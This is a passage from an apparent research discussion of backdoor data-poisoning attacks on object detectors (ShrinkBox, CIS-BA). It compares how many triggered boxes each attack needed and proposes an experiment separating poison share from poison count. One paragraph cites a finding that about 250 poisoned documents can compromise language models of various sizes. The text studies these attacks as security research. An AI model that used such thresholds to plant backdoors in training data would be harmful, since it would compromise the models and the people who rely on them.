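This also depends on how the length of training is set. Over 50 passes through the dataset, the detector trains on each triggered example 50 times, whatever the dataset's size. But if training stops after a fixed number of steps, a larger dataset with the same number of triggered examples gives the detector fewer encounters with the trigger, so the share of triggered examples matters again.

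*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

No comparable test seems to exist for detectors. ShrinkBox reached 96 percent success with 592 boxes, or 1.7 percent of KITTI's, and CIS-BA leveled off at about 2,200 boxes, or 0.26 percent of COCO's. CIS-BA's number is almost four times as large and its share less than a sixth as large, but the two attacks also differ in their detectors, triggers and goals.

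CIS-BA's threshold may depend on the share of trigger images with false labels rather than on the number of examples. People under umbrellas appear in ordinary photographs, so this trigger, unlike a checkered square, can come with correct labels. All the suitable images make up 1.5 percent of COCO. If Zhao and colleagues left the remaining images correctly labeled when they tested lower rates, then at 0.9 percent about 60 percent of the group had false labels, and the leveling-off could mark the point where false labels had become a clear majority. If they removed the remaining images, the threshold reflects how many examples the detector needs. Their description fits either procedure.

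Researchers could test whether the attack's success depends on the share of boxes with the trigger or on their absolute number. They could train the same type of detector on COCO subsets of different sizes, keep the number of triggered boxes the same, and compare the success rates. They would need to do this once with the same number of passes through the data for every subset and once with the same number of training steps.
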